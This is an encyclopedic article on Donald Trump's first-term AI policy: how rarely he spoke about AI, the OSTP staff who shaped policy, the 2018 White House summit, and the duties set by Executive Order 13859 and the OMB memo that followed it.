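# Donald Trump's first-term statements on AI and Executive Order 13859

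## Who made AI policy in Trump's first White House

Donald Trump signed two executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI) during his first term as president of the United States, from January 2017 to January 2021. Executive Order 13859, signed in February 2019, set out a federal strategy for keeping the country ahead in AI. Executive Order 13960, signed in December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI. Trump rarely spoke about the subject. A small group of aides in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) did most of the work on AI policy, and they had no director for nearly two years.

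When officials of the period talked about AI, they usually meant self-driving cars, drones, image recognition or software that reads medical scans. Few of them had chatbots in mind. In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design beneath today's language models. OpenAI released GPT-3, its first model to attract attention outside the field, in 2020. As Friedland recounts in *What a Second Trump Term Means for AI Policy*, ChatGPT followed in 2022. By then Trump had been out of office for well over a year.

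### The offices and their powers

An executive order is a signed, published instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can use one to tell agencies what to study, what to publish and what to favor in their budgets, and to set deadlines. Bloomberg Government, in *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding*, counted 11 directives in the 2019 order, due within 90 to 180 days. Only Congress can appropriate money, and an order does not bind the next president. Deb Raji, a fellow at Mozilla whom Friedland cites, said that executive branch policy is easier to enact than legislation and much easier to undo. Raji was referring to Joe Biden's AI policies, but the same applies to Trump's.

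Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology, including the research budget. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more leverage because it oversees agency budgets and issues guidance that agencies must follow. Each year the two offices jointly tell agencies which fields of research to prioritize. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on technical standards. The White House coordinates research across agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body. The administration formed the Select Committee on AI under that council in 2018.

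These offices coordinated AI policy but did not dictate it. Michael Kratsios, who led the AI work at OSTP, described the White House as "a convener and a coordinator" and the agencies as the front line of AI policy.

### What the new administration inherited

Barack Obama's staff left their successors 23 recommendations on AI in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. They wanted agencies to release more data for training AI systems, spend steadily more on basic research, and take extra care that any AI they used in consequential decisions about individuals worked and was fair. Their advice on regulation was cautious. Officials should first ask whether existing rules already covered a risk, and if new rules threatened to slow useful inventions,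 they should look for less costly rules that did not sacrifice safety. A companion plan set priorities for federally funded research.

The Executive Office of the President published a separate report on jobs, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a month before Trump took office. It cited estimates that automation threatened 9 to 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. For comparison, it noted that shrinking and closing businesses already eliminate about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. The report predicted that the damage would fall mostly on lower-paid and less-educated workers. It proposed investing in AI, training people for new work, and strengthening the safety net for those who lost out. It described all this as a challenge "for the next Administration and its successors".

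The Trump administration's first notable comment on AI dismissed the threat to jobs. On March 24, 2017, at an event hosted by the news site Axios, the journalist Mike Allen asked Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin about AI and the workforce. According to the transcript that Gizmodo Australia published with the video, Mnuchin said that AI taking over American jobs was so far off that it was "not even on my radar screen". When Allen suggested seven years, he replied, "I think it's 50 to 100 more years." Scripps News also has "my", but Axios, in *Mnuchin* (2017), printed "not even on our radar screen". Scripps News noted that on the same day the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had put 38 percent of US jobs at potentially high risk of automation by the early 2030s.

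Later retellings exaggerated the remark. A Washington Post article that ran in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in May 2018 reported that Mnuchin had said artificial intelligence itself was not on his radar screen, but he had been answering a question about jobs. His answer was still very different from the report that Obama's economists had finished three months before he spoke, and it drew quick condemnation from the technology industry.

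On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a national AI plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Its core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The planners also acknowledged weaknesses, including gaps in basic theory and high-end chips and a shortage of top talent.

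Elsa Kania, who helped translate China's AI plan, told The New York Times that the Obama-era documents of 2016 seemed to have been the impetus for the plan (*As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*).

### Kratsios and the vacant directorship

Before joining the government, Kratsios worked as an analyst on Wall Street and later as chief of staff at one of Peter Thiel's funds, the New York Times reported. Thiel, a technology investor, had backed Trump in the 2016 election. By June 2017 Kratsios was deputy assistant to the president and deputy US chief technology officer, and in that role he opened an OSTP event on emerging technology. According to the White House (2017), the event had breakout sessions on drones, 5G and connected devices, and investment, but none on AI.

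AI entered policy through the budget. In August 2017, Kratsios and OMB director Mick Mulvaney sent agencies their yearly guidance on research priorities, which named machine learning and autonomous systems for the first time. The president's budget request of February 2018 also listed AI as a priority. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 mentioned AI among the technologies critical to growth and security, but C4ISRNET (2018), a defense technology outlet, found it unclear how the administration meant to advance the technology.

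By February 2018, Trump had not named a director of OSTP, and four other senior posts in the office were vacant. Kratsios ran the office in the interim. In mid-2018, FedScoop's *White House continues push for public-private collaboration on AI* called him the office's "de facto head."

Critics took the vacancy as a sign of indifference. Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, told the New York Times that people in the field were still waiting for direction. Jack Clark, then in charge of policy at OpenAI, saw several small government initiatives but no central national strategy. Thomas Kalil, a senior OSTP official under Obama, objected to the administration's 2018 budget, which one scientific association estimated would cut science and technology research by 15 percent. Kratsios rejected these criticisms, saying that AI had been a priority "since Day 1" and that many of his staff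 were working on it.

### The summit of May 2018

Three months later, on May 10, 2018, Kratsios and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held a one-day meeting at the White House called "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry". OSTP's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) puts attendance at more than 100 people, including officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and executives. News outlets disagreed on the number of companies, from "more than 30" to "more than 40". Purdue University's *White House artificial intelligence summit includes Purdue expert* (2018) gives 38, which matches the guest list that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette described the day before.

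That list included Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, as well as companies that use AI rather than build it, such as Ford, Pfizer, United Airlines and the dairy cooperative Land O'Lakes. Amazon planned to send Rohit Prasad, head scientist for its voice assistant Alexa, and Facebook planned to send Jerome Pesenti, its vice president for AI. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, was among the White House officials who took part, according to a Reuters report published by VOA as *Official*.

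OSTP kept the press out of the discussions. Reporters relied on copies of Kratsios's prepared remarks and on what participants told them, so the fullest account is OSTP's own. Participants split into groups, first to discuss issues common to all industries (research, the workforce, and regulatory barriers) and then by sector (farming, energy and manufacturing, finance, health care, and transportation).

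In his remarks Kratsios called for a "free-market approach" to scientific discovery. The government would fund basic research and give access to the national laboratories and more of its data, but it would not dictate what private companies researched, and otherwise it would often do best to get out of the way. He argued that nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off or cut the lines before Alexander Graham Bell's first telephone call. He said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and would not accept international commitments born of fear about worst cases. Barriers at home, he argued, would only push inventions abroad. He said of drones that "what saves lives in Rwanda is banned in Raleigh", because they were delivering medicines in Africa while American rules held them back.

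Kratsios disagreed with Mnuchin about jobs. He said some displacement was "inevitable" and the country could not sit idle, "hoping eventually the market will sort it out". The remedies he listed were apprenticeships, federal grants for short retraining courses, and at least $200 million a year for science and computing education. These resemble the second of the Obama strategies, training, but he did not list the third, a stronger safety net.

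Trump's White House differed less from Obama's on regulation than the rhetoric suggests. According to the Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post, *White House assures Google, Facebook AI won’t get heavy hand*, Obama's officials had also warned against a rush to regulate. But they had also demanded assurance that AI systems would operate safely and securely, and the 2018 summit gave this less attention. OSTP's summary lists four takeaways, on research, workforce, regulatory barriers and uses in particular industries, and none concerns safety, bias or privacy. Yet Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said in a statement that privacy, cybersecurity and ethics deserved careful analysis, and Arvind Krishna of IBM said he had told the meeting that AI should be able to explain its conclusions so that people can trust it.

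The Select Committee on AI was the only new institution to come out of the day. OSTP, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, co-chaired it. The other members were senior research officials from the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, along with representatives of OMB and the National Security Council. GeekWire reported that Walter Copan, the director of NIST, took Commerce's seat. Under its charter, the committee was to advise the White House on research priorities, help agencies plan together, encourage partnerships with companies and universities, and find ways to open federal data and computing power to outside researchers. It had no regulatory authority, and its charter was due to expire on December 31, 2020. An Obama-era subcommittee on machine learning continued under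 the new committee, whose members were more senior.

### Was the United States falling behind?

Many of those invited welcomed the summit and thought it overdue. O'Brien (2018), *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, an Associated Press report, opened by noting that Trump had said little, if anything, about AI. It quoted Dean Garfield, head of a technology trade group, as saying "Better late than never". Robert Seamans, an economist in the Obama White House, called the period before the summit "a huge missed opportunity". John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, pointed out that his old job was still unfilled after 15 months. There were repeated comparisons with other governments. China had an AI plan, and the European Commission wanted at least $24 billion of public and private investment by 2020. Naveen Rao of Intel acknowledged that the United States had "a nice lead that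 happened organically", but said other countries were getting organized.

The White House gave a different account. Kratsios said in his remarks that America had nearly twice as many AI startups as its closest competitor and 13 of the top 20 universities for the subject. In a fact sheet for the summit, the White House credited Trump with the first budget request to make AI a research priority and the first National Security Strategy to stress AI's importance for the military. It also cited new guidance for driverless cars, a drone trial program, a statement on AI negotiated with the other G7 countries, and the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the first AI-based diagnostic device, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes.

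Much of this does not address the criticism. The figures on startups and universities describe a lead that Rao had already conceded and the administration had inherited. The driverless-car guidance updated a 2016 policy. The fact sheet's claim that federal spending on unclassified research in AI and related technologies had grown by over 40 percent since 2015 is hard to check. An Obama-era OSTP report had put the 2015 total at about $1 billion. For 2017, the Trump administration gave the New York Times a figure of $3 billion but warned that the two numbers were not comparable, and three months later OSTP's figure was "more than $2 billion". A 40 percent rise from $1 billion would give $1.4 billion, so the counts must have covered different things. Fiscal 2017 also began in October 2016, while Obama was still president, so the growth is a poor measure of the effect of Trump's own budgets.

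Both sides agreed that the United States was ahead in 2018, but they disagreed about whether it needed a government plan to stay there. Defense Secretary James Mattis agreed with the critics that it did. Shortly after the summit, he wrote to Trump urging a national strategy that would draw in the "whole of country" and suggesting a presidential commission to inspire it, MeriTalk reported.

### A director, and the staff around him

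The vacancy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ended in January 2019, when the Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier as director. According to OSTP's *Science & Technology Highlights in the Second Year of the Trump Administration*, he was a specialist in extreme weather who had taught at the University of Oklahoma for more than three decades and served on the National Science Board. Trump signed the first AI order only weeks later, on February 11, so the staff who had run the office without a director had presumably done most of the preparation.

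Lynne Parker, a roboticist from the University of Tennessee, joined OSTP in 2018 as assistant director for AI and later became deputy US chief technology officer. Kratsios kept the technology portfolio under Droegemeier and had become US chief technology officer by September 2019. He became OSTP director in Trump's second term. In January 2026, he traced the administration's current AI strategy back to the 2019 order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026).

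## What Trump said about AI, and how rarely

Trump rarely talked about AI between 2017 and 2021, though Kratsios and his colleagues often did. The only spoken mention found in the transcripts of Trump's technology and workforce events is one sentence at Davos, Switzerland, in January 2020. He gave many other speeches and interviews and tweeted often, so a few more mentions may exist.

Accounts of Trump's views on AI often mix what he said aloud with documents he signed and quotations that others attributed to him, which makes the record look fuller than it is. For example, in *Trump signs AI initiative to ensure American leadership* (2019), the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN took a sentence from the text of Executive Order 13859 and added "Trump said". The table below separates these three kinds of evidence. It marks an item as attributed if White House staff put his words into a publication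 about AI, even if he did say them aloud about something else.

| Date | Occasion | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, 2017 | American Technology Council | Spoken | Federal computer systems, cyberattacks, jobs; no AI |
| June 22, 2017 | Meeting on emerging technology | Spoken | "New technological revolutions"; no AI |
| December 2017 | National Security Strategy | Signed | AI among the technologies critical to growth and security |
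| May 10, 2018 | White House fact sheet on AI | Attributed | The June 22 line, above a list of AI policies |
| February 5, 2019 | State of the Union | Spoken | "Industries of the future", none of them named |
| February 7, 2019 | White House fact sheet | Attributed | The State of the Union line, above AI and three other fields |
| February 11, 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | Signed | AI throughout |
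| March 6, 2019 | American Workforce Policy Advisory Board | Spoken | Factories, immigration, hiring; no AI |
| March 27, 2019 | OSTP slides on AI | Attributed | The June 22 line again |
| April 12, 2019 | Event on 5G networks | Spoken | 5G as a race the country must win |
| January 21, 2020 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Spoken | AI named in one sentence, on worker training |
| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Signed | AI throughout |

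### Two meetings in June 2017

Trump met technology executives twice in four days. The first meeting, on June 19, was with the American Technology Council, a White House group set up to modernize the government's computer systems. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, attended. Trump opened by announcing the death of Otto Warmbier, an American student whom North Korea had held prisoner. He then talked about outdated federal systems, cyberattacks and veterans' medical records, and promised savings of up to a trillion dollars over ten years. AI does not come up in the published text, *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion With the American Technology Council* (2017). Trump told the executives that he saw their industry "from the standpoint of jobs and other things" and that they viewed it "somewhat differently".

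On June 22 Trump joined the guests at the OSTP event that Kratsios had opened, including Jeffrey Immelt of General Electric and Steve Case, a cofounder of America Online. In *Remarks at a Meeting With Business Leaders* (2017), he complained about regulation, declared Obama's health care law dead, and asked the executives how government could help them produce new breakthroughs. He pointed to China as a competitor and said he wanted the United States to be number one. He said the country was "on the verge of new technological revolutions" that could improve almost every part of life, enrich workers and their families, and open frontiers in science, medicine and communication. He did not name AI or anything else as one of these revolutions.

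Both transcripts break off when the guests begin to introduce themselves. According to an editor's note, part of the June 22 text could not be verified because of gaps in the audio. Somebody may well have raised AI later in either meeting, and Trump may have answered. But he did not make it a theme of his opening remarks, even with some of the industry's best-known executives in front of him.

OSTP nonetheless presented the line about revolutions as Trump's statement on AI. A full repost on a trade news site (MHProNews' *White House Official Statement on Artificial Intelligence*) shows the line at the top of the White House fact sheet for the May 2018 summit, attributed to Trump. Lynne Parker of OSTP used it again in a slide presentation of March 27, 2019, *Overview of Administration Activities in Artificial Intelligence*. The second slide, headed "Artificial Intelligence: an Administration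 Perspective", quotes Kratsios on AI's "tremendous potential as a tool to empower the American worker" and, below that, Trump's line from 2017, with no date or occasion.

A reader of that slide would think both men were talking about AI. The quotation is genuine, and "new technological revolutions" can include AI, but using it this way was a stretch. By March 2019 Trump had signed an executive order on AI, yet OSTP quoted a speech from 21 months earlier about technology in general. Most likely, his staff had no more direct statement of his to quote.

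### "Industries of the future"

Official documents said more about AI than the president's speeches did. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 described AI as progressing rapidly, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons", C4ISRNET reported. In July 2018 Trump signed an order creating the National Council for the American Worker, which Parker's slides present as a response to workforce changes from AI and automation.

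At the council's first meeting, on September 17, 2018, Trump himself focused on vocational education. According to the White House transcript, he recalled the vocational schools of his youth and the people there who could fix engines, lay brick or do plumbing, a talent he said his college classmates lacked. He wanted companies to do the training because he thought government would do it worse. He said that "jobs are much different today than they were even 10 years ago" but did not explain why.

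Trump's best opportunity to speak to the whole country about AI came on February 5, 2019, six days before he signed the first AI order. In his State of the Union speech, published as *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2019), he asked Congress for an infrastructure bill that would include "investments in the cutting-edge industries of the future". He called this a necessity, then turned to prescription drug prices. MeriTalk noted that he did not name any of the industries.

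Trump said nothing about AI or how to govern it in the speech, but his aides raised the subject for him. While he spoke, OSTP posted messages on Twitter about AI, 5G (the fifth generation of mobile networks), quantum science and advanced manufacturing. Kratsios put out a statement crediting "President Trump's commitment to American leadership" in all four fields. Andy Halataei of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, then responded to the staff's version of the speech, praising the president's call for investment and speaking of the "responsible growth and governance of AI".

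Two days later, the phrase had become an official label. The White House's *America Will Dominate the Industries of the Future* (2019) opened with Trump's sentence from the speech and stated that he had "focused on four key technologies" since his inauguration, with AI listed first. As evidence of his focus on AI, it cited administrative actions taken under his authority rather than anything he had said: the National Security Strategy, the yearly guidance on research budgets, the Select Committee on AI, and the National Council for the American Worker.

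### The day of the order, and after

Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter and adviser, and Chris Liddell, the deputy chief of staff, planned to attend a signing ceremony for Executive Order 13859 on February 11, 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump signs order prioritizing AI research spending* (2019). If Trump made a speech there, it is hard to find. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, lists ten sets of remarks and interviews from the days up to and including February 11. They include his remarks on signing a memorandum about women's economic development, but none on the AI order. He may have said a few words in the room that nobody transcribed.

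He did speak in public that day. At 3:41 p.m., before leaving for a rally in El Paso, Texas, he met a group of sheriffs and talked about crime and the border wall. The text, *Remarks in a Meeting With Sheriffs and an Exchange With Reporters* (2019), contains no reference to AI or the order. He brought up technology only when arguing for the wall, saying the government could have "beautiful drones flying all over the place" but they would not work without a wall.

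On March 6 he met with the American Workforce Policy Advisory Board, whose members included Tim Cook of Apple and Ginni Rometty of IBM. The White House listed this board on its AI website, under policies for the American worker. Trump never mentions AI in *Remarks at a Meeting of the American Workforce Policy Advisory Board* (2019). The transcript omits the middle of Cook's and Rometty's statements, so one of them may have mentioned it.

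His remarks suggest that automation was not on his mind because he thought the country had too few workers. Unemployment was about 3.7 percent, companies were opening factories, and he told the executives that he would let in more immigrants, legally and on merit, because "we have to have workers". He was pleased that employers were so short of staff that they had begun hiring former prisoners. Seeing a shortage of workers, he had little reason to bring up machines that replace people and some reason to welcome them, though he did not argue for them on those grounds.

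### How he talked about 5G

Five weeks later, on April 12, 2019, Trump held a White House event on 5G and spoke at length about the emerging technology. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Discusses Deployment of 5G Wireless Networks* (2019) counts 2,485 words from him over about fourteen and a half minutes, 72 percent of all the words at the event.

Trump explained what 5G was for. He said the new networks would be up to 100 times faster than 4G and would make farms more productive, factories more competitive and health care easier to reach. He cited estimates that the wireless industry would invest $275 billion and create 3 million jobs. He rejected government-led investment, which he said "won't be nearly as good, nearly as fast". Instead, his administration would free up radio spectrum and make local authorities approve new equipment within 90 days. He also joked about 6G. "The race to 5G is a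 race America must win," he said, and he called it a "powerful industry of the future". He had used the phrase in his State of the Union, but this time he applied it to a particular industry.

Much of this probably came from prepared text, as it does for any president, but the same staff could have written him a speech about AI. One guess is that 5G gave him familiar things to talk about, such as construction permits, private investment and a rising number, while AI in 2019 had nothing equivalent to a cell tower. It may also have been his aides, not Trump, who decided which events to hold.

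### One sentence at Davos

The spoken mention came on January 21, 2020, at the World Economic Forum. Most of the speech, *Remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland* (2020), was about the American economy, including jobs, tax cuts, deregulation, trade deals and energy. In a passage on the National Council for the American Worker, Trump said he wanted every citizen to have the skills to succeed in "tomorrow's workplace", adding, "This includes critical industries like artificial intelligence, quantum computing, and 5G." He then discussed Ivanka Trump's campaign to get companies to pledge training places, which he said had reached almost 15 million students and workers.

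Trump named AI as an industry that needed trained people, and he included it in a list that closely followed one his aides had drawn up a year earlier. He expressed no view on what AI could do, how the government should regulate it, or whether it was dangerous.

Later in the speech he attacked "perennial prophets of doom" and said that Americans "continue to embrace technology, not to shun it". His target was evidently environmental warnings rather than fears about AI. He had just been talking about energy and planting trees, and his examples of false prophecy were overpopulation, mass starvation and the end of oil.

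### What observers made of his silence

Well before Davos, journalists had noticed how rarely Trump spoke about AI. In a column in The Week titled *Trump is MIA on AI*, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, advised the White House to go back to Obama's 2016 plan and hire a proper science adviser. O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter who wrote in May 2018 that Trump had said little if anything on the subject, compared him with the leaders of France and Britain, who had talked about investing in AI and about ethical limits on it. Trump had publicly stressed neither the economic promise of automation nor its dangers.

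Kratsios spoke at a conference on the future of work that MIT Technology Review held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, while OSTP still had no director. He said that the administration was committed to leading in AI, but he "dodged questions" about what Trump himself thought of it, according to Fox Business' *Trump tech adviser defends commitment to tech research*. OSTP had fewer than 60 people, about half as many as under Obama, and Kratsios defended that size as closer to its historical average.

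The official best placed to report a presidential view on AI did not do so when asked in public. This reveals little about Trump's opinion, because an aide may avoid such a question if he does not know the answer, knows it but finds it awkward, or does not want to speak for the president.

When the first order appeared, some commentators treated it as a sign that Trump had come late to AI. Lashinsky (2019), in *President Trump’s A.I. Plan Is Management Consultant Fluff*, wrote that "Donald Trump has discovered artificial intelligence." Euronews (2019) noted that the White House had been "silent" when China published its national plan in 2017. O'Brien (2019), in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, cited the "brief mention of technology" in the State of the Union as an earlier sign of presidential interest, but quoted no speech or tweet by Trump about AI itself.

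### Lack of interest, or delegation?

The simplest explanation is that AI did not interest Trump much. The best evidence is the 5G event, which shows that he did not leave every technical subject to his staff, so his silence on AI means more than it otherwise would. He also did not mention AI on occasions that seemed well suited to it, including a State of the Union less than a week before he signed an order on the subject. The long vacancy at the head of OSTP is consistent with this explanation, though it concerns science in general rather than AI.

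But presidents delegate most of their governments' work, and what they sign, unlike most of what they say, has legal force. Some people who followed AI policy judged Trump by what he signed. Gary Shapiro, the head of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, issued a statement titled *Thank you, President Trump, for Making AI a Priority* (2019). Representative Pete Olson, a co-chair of the AI Caucus in Congress, tweeted that he was encouraged that the president was "recognizing AI’s impact" through the order, and CIO Dive reproduced the tweet. Both men had reason to flatter Trump, since they wanted more federal attention to AI and thanking a president is a common way to ask for more. Their point still holds, because agencies had to act on the order whether or not Trump ever discussed it.

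Delegation explains how the orders could be issued without a speech. It is a less convincing reason to think that Trump's silence did no harm. The 2019 order came with no new funding, and R. David Edelman, who had advised Obama on technology policy, told Euronews that "new money actually drives priorities". To get new money, a president has to persuade Congress, and presidents do that by speaking. When Trump addressed both houses on February 5, 2019, he asked them to invest in industries but left it to his staff to name them.

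These explanations are compatible, and the evidence partly supports each. AI was a priority for part of Trump's administration, and he was willing to put his authority behind that work, but he seems to have had little wish to talk about it. Public transcripts are a poor guide to how much he thought about AI in private, especially since many of them end when the cameras leave. A forgotten remark or two from a rally or interview would raise the count of mentions from one to two or three, but it would take something more substantial to show that he had a developed view.

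### The second term

Trump has since spoken about AI far more often. On July 23, 2025, six months into his second term, he gave a speech on AI policy and signed executive orders at the same event. He spoke for 54 minutes and used 9,019 words, according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), more than three times the length of his 2019 remarks on 5G. He now also brings up AI unprompted. At an event for small businesses in May 2026, he boasted that "we’re leading China in AI" and conceded that AI would probably eliminate jobs as well as create many, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026).

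The change is smaller in his most formal speeches. His State of the Union of February 2026 lasted 108 minutes, the longest ever, and he mentioned AI twice. He first referred briefly to Melania Trump's work on AI in education, and later described a plan to make large technology companies build or buy their own electricity supplies for data centers. Axios' *Trump goes quiet on AI in State of the Union address* put the AI passages at around 200 of the speech's 10,600 words.

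## Executive Order 13859 and what followed from it

On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which named the government's AI strategy the American AI Initiative. Technology companies and universities had been pressing for such a strategy. O'Brien reported that in December 2018 the White House asked the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm for ideas.

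Under the order's five principles, the United States must achieve technical breakthroughs, develop standards and lower barriers to safe testing and deployment, and train its workers. It must also earn public trust by protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values", and open foreign markets to American AI while keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Trump did not name China. The principle on public trust was a change from the White House summit nine months earlier, whose official summary had no takeaway on safety, bias or privacy.

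Six objectives turned these principles into work for agencies:

- sustained investment in research
- better access to federal data, models and computing power
- fewer barriers to using AI
- technical standards that resist attack and reflect federal priorities
- training for researchers and workers
- an action plan to protect the American advantage

The co-chairs of the Select Committee on AI decided which agencies had to pursue them.

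### Who had to do what, and by when

Executive orders give commands with the word "shall", but an agency that "shall consider" something can still decide against it. The table sorts the main duties by whether the agency must do something or only consider it, with deadlines counted from the day of signing.

| Who | Duty | Due | Firm or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies that fund or do research | Consider AI a research priority and budget an "appropriate" amount | Fiscal 2020 onward | Soft |
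| The same agencies | Report AI programs and estimated spending to OMB and OSTP | Yearly, within 90 days of getting their appropriations | Firm |
| OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models need better access or quality | May 12, 2019 | Firm |
| OMB | Update guidance on inventories of data and source code | June 11, 2019 | Firm |
| All agencies | Consider ways to improve the data that researchers most want | August 10, 2019 | Soft |
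| Defense, Commerce, Energy, Health and Human Services, NASA, National Science Foundation | Favor AI projects when allotting supercomputer time, where appropriate | None | Soft |
| Select Committee on AI | Report to the president on cloud computing for AI research | August 10, 2019 | Firm |
| OMB | Issue a memo on regulating AI | August 10, 2019 | Firm |
| Agencies that regulate | Submit plans for following the memo | 180 days after the memo | Firm |
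| NIST | Issue a plan for federal work on technical standards | August 10, 2019 | Firm |
| Agencies that give education grants | Consider AI a priority in fellowship and service programs | None | Soft |
| Select Committee on AI | Recommend steps on AI education and training | May 12, 2019 | Firm |
| National security adviser | Deliver a plan to protect American AI technology | June 11, 2019 | Firm |

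An agency could meet almost any of the order's firm duties by writing a document. For money, computing time and student places, Trump mostly asked agencies to consider AI or to favor it where appropriate. He told research agencies that they "shall budget an amount" for AI but did not specify the amount. The order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gave nobody a right to sue if an agency ignored it.

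The order required agencies only to consider making AI a priority in their fellowship programs, but it said any program they chose "shall give preference to American citizens" as far as the law allowed. The eligible programs ran from high school courses to awards for young professors and direct commissions in the armed forces.

The protection plan came from a second document Trump issued the same day, a National Security Presidential Memorandum titled "Protecting the United States Advantage in Artificial Intelligence and Related Critical Technologies". The order allowed officials to classify the plan "in full or in part". Once Trump approved it, every agency that had received the memorandum had to apply the plan to all its AI work, including work under the public order. Officials might therefore have had to follow classified rules when deciding whether to release a dataset to outside researchers.

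The oddest part of the order is its definition of artificial intelligence, which "means the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes, data sets and standards. This is circular, and it describes a budget rather than a technology. It makes some sense for adding up what agencies spend, but none in the section on regulation, where OMB had to advise agencies on private companies' products. Congress had already put a usable definition into a defense act in August 2018. It covered, among other things, systems that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. OMB later used that definition in its memo on regulation, and NIST wrote its own.

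### The memo on regulation

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had until August 10, 2019 to issue the memo, and it had to publish a draft for comment first. The Office of Science and Technology Policy released the draft on January 7, 2020, 150 days after the deadline for the final version, according to the law firm Covington's *AI Update* (2020). OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) appeared in the Federal Register on January 13, and the public had 60 days to respond. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed the final text 465 days late, on November 17, 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the election.

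The delay pushed back the plans that regulators had to submit within 180 days of the memo. That period ended on a Sunday, and Vought set the deadline for the next day, May 17, 2021, almost four months into Joe Biden's presidency. If OMB had issued the memo on time, the plans would have been due on February 6, 2020, with nearly a year of Trump's term left. *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, a note from the law firm Wiley, described the memo as "pushing agency planning into the new year and a new Administration".

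*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), also known as M-21-06, was addressed to all agencies, including independent regulators. It focused on "narrow" AI, meaning software that learns to do specialized tasks, and did not cover the government's own use of AI. Vought's main instruction was to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Agencies were not to hold AI systems to "an impossibly high standard", and should compare them with whatever they would replace. If an AI application made something less risky, the rules should presumably permit it. Agencies should consider new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Vought also raised the possibility of using federal authority against state laws that were inconsistent, burdensome or duplicative and prevented a national market from forming.

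The memo contained ten principles:

1. public trust
2. public participation
3. scientific integrity
4. risk assessment
5. benefits and costs
6. flexibility
7. fairness
8. disclosure
9. safety and security
10. coordination between agencies

Much of this applied ordinary American regulatory practice to a new subject, as Vought acknowledged. Agencies should treat high-risk uses more strictly than low-risk ones, and set performance targets rather than technical specifications. Instead of writing rules, they could often publish guidance, grant waivers for pilot projects or rely on voluntary standards.

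In an appendix, Vought warned that an AI system pursuing its assigned goals may depart from the "original human intent" and cause unintended harm. AI researchers call this the alignment problem. He thought existing ways of handling risk were still relevant, since people have always had to delegate decisions, but said AI might strain those methods.

Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* credited the White House with a reasonable scope and a "nuanced understanding of AI", but raised concerns about the guidance's long-term effect on regulation. The title criticizes the guidance's emphasis. Vought did discuss discrimination, privacy and safety, but his passage on fairness starts with AI's potential to reduce human prejudice and only then turns to the bias it can introduce. Regulators who wanted to wait could have found many reasons to do so in the memo.

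Each agency's plan had to list the laws that gave it power over AI, the information it collected from companies, the regulatory barriers that outsiders had reported, and high-priority uses of AI in its field. OMB also asked for any planned rules, and agencies had to post their plans online. The Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), dated three months after the deadline, consists of a statement that the department "has no information in response". Energy may have had little to report because it is chiefly a research and weapons department, and its response is weak evidence of how other agencies complied. Stanford researchers later checked compliance across more agencies.

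### The standards plan and the one-year report

NIST submitted its plan for technical standards on August 9, 2019, one day before the deadline. Technical standards are agreed documents that set terms, tests and requirements so that products from different makers can work together and buyers can compare them. In the United States, private bodies write most of these standards, while federal agencies contribute expertise and later cite the standards in rules and contracts.

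NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) named nine areas where AI needed standards, among them terminology, data, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. It had four recommendations for the government:

- coordinate agencies' work on standards better
- pay for research into how to measure trustworthiness
- expand partnerships with companies
- work with like-minded countries

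Agencies could take part in a standards project at one of four levels, from monitoring it to leading it. NIST cautioned that a standard written too early can lock in immature technology, while one written too late may come after the market has committed to something else. NIST also reported broad agreement that AI standards had to take account of societal and ethical issues, but said it was "not clear how that should be done".

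Vought instructed agencies to use the plan when they took part in standards work. According to a subsequent NIST report, a congressional committee later asked for an account of what the Commerce Department had done about the plan's recommendations. Of the documents Trump commissioned in the order, the plan can be traced most clearly from instruction to use.

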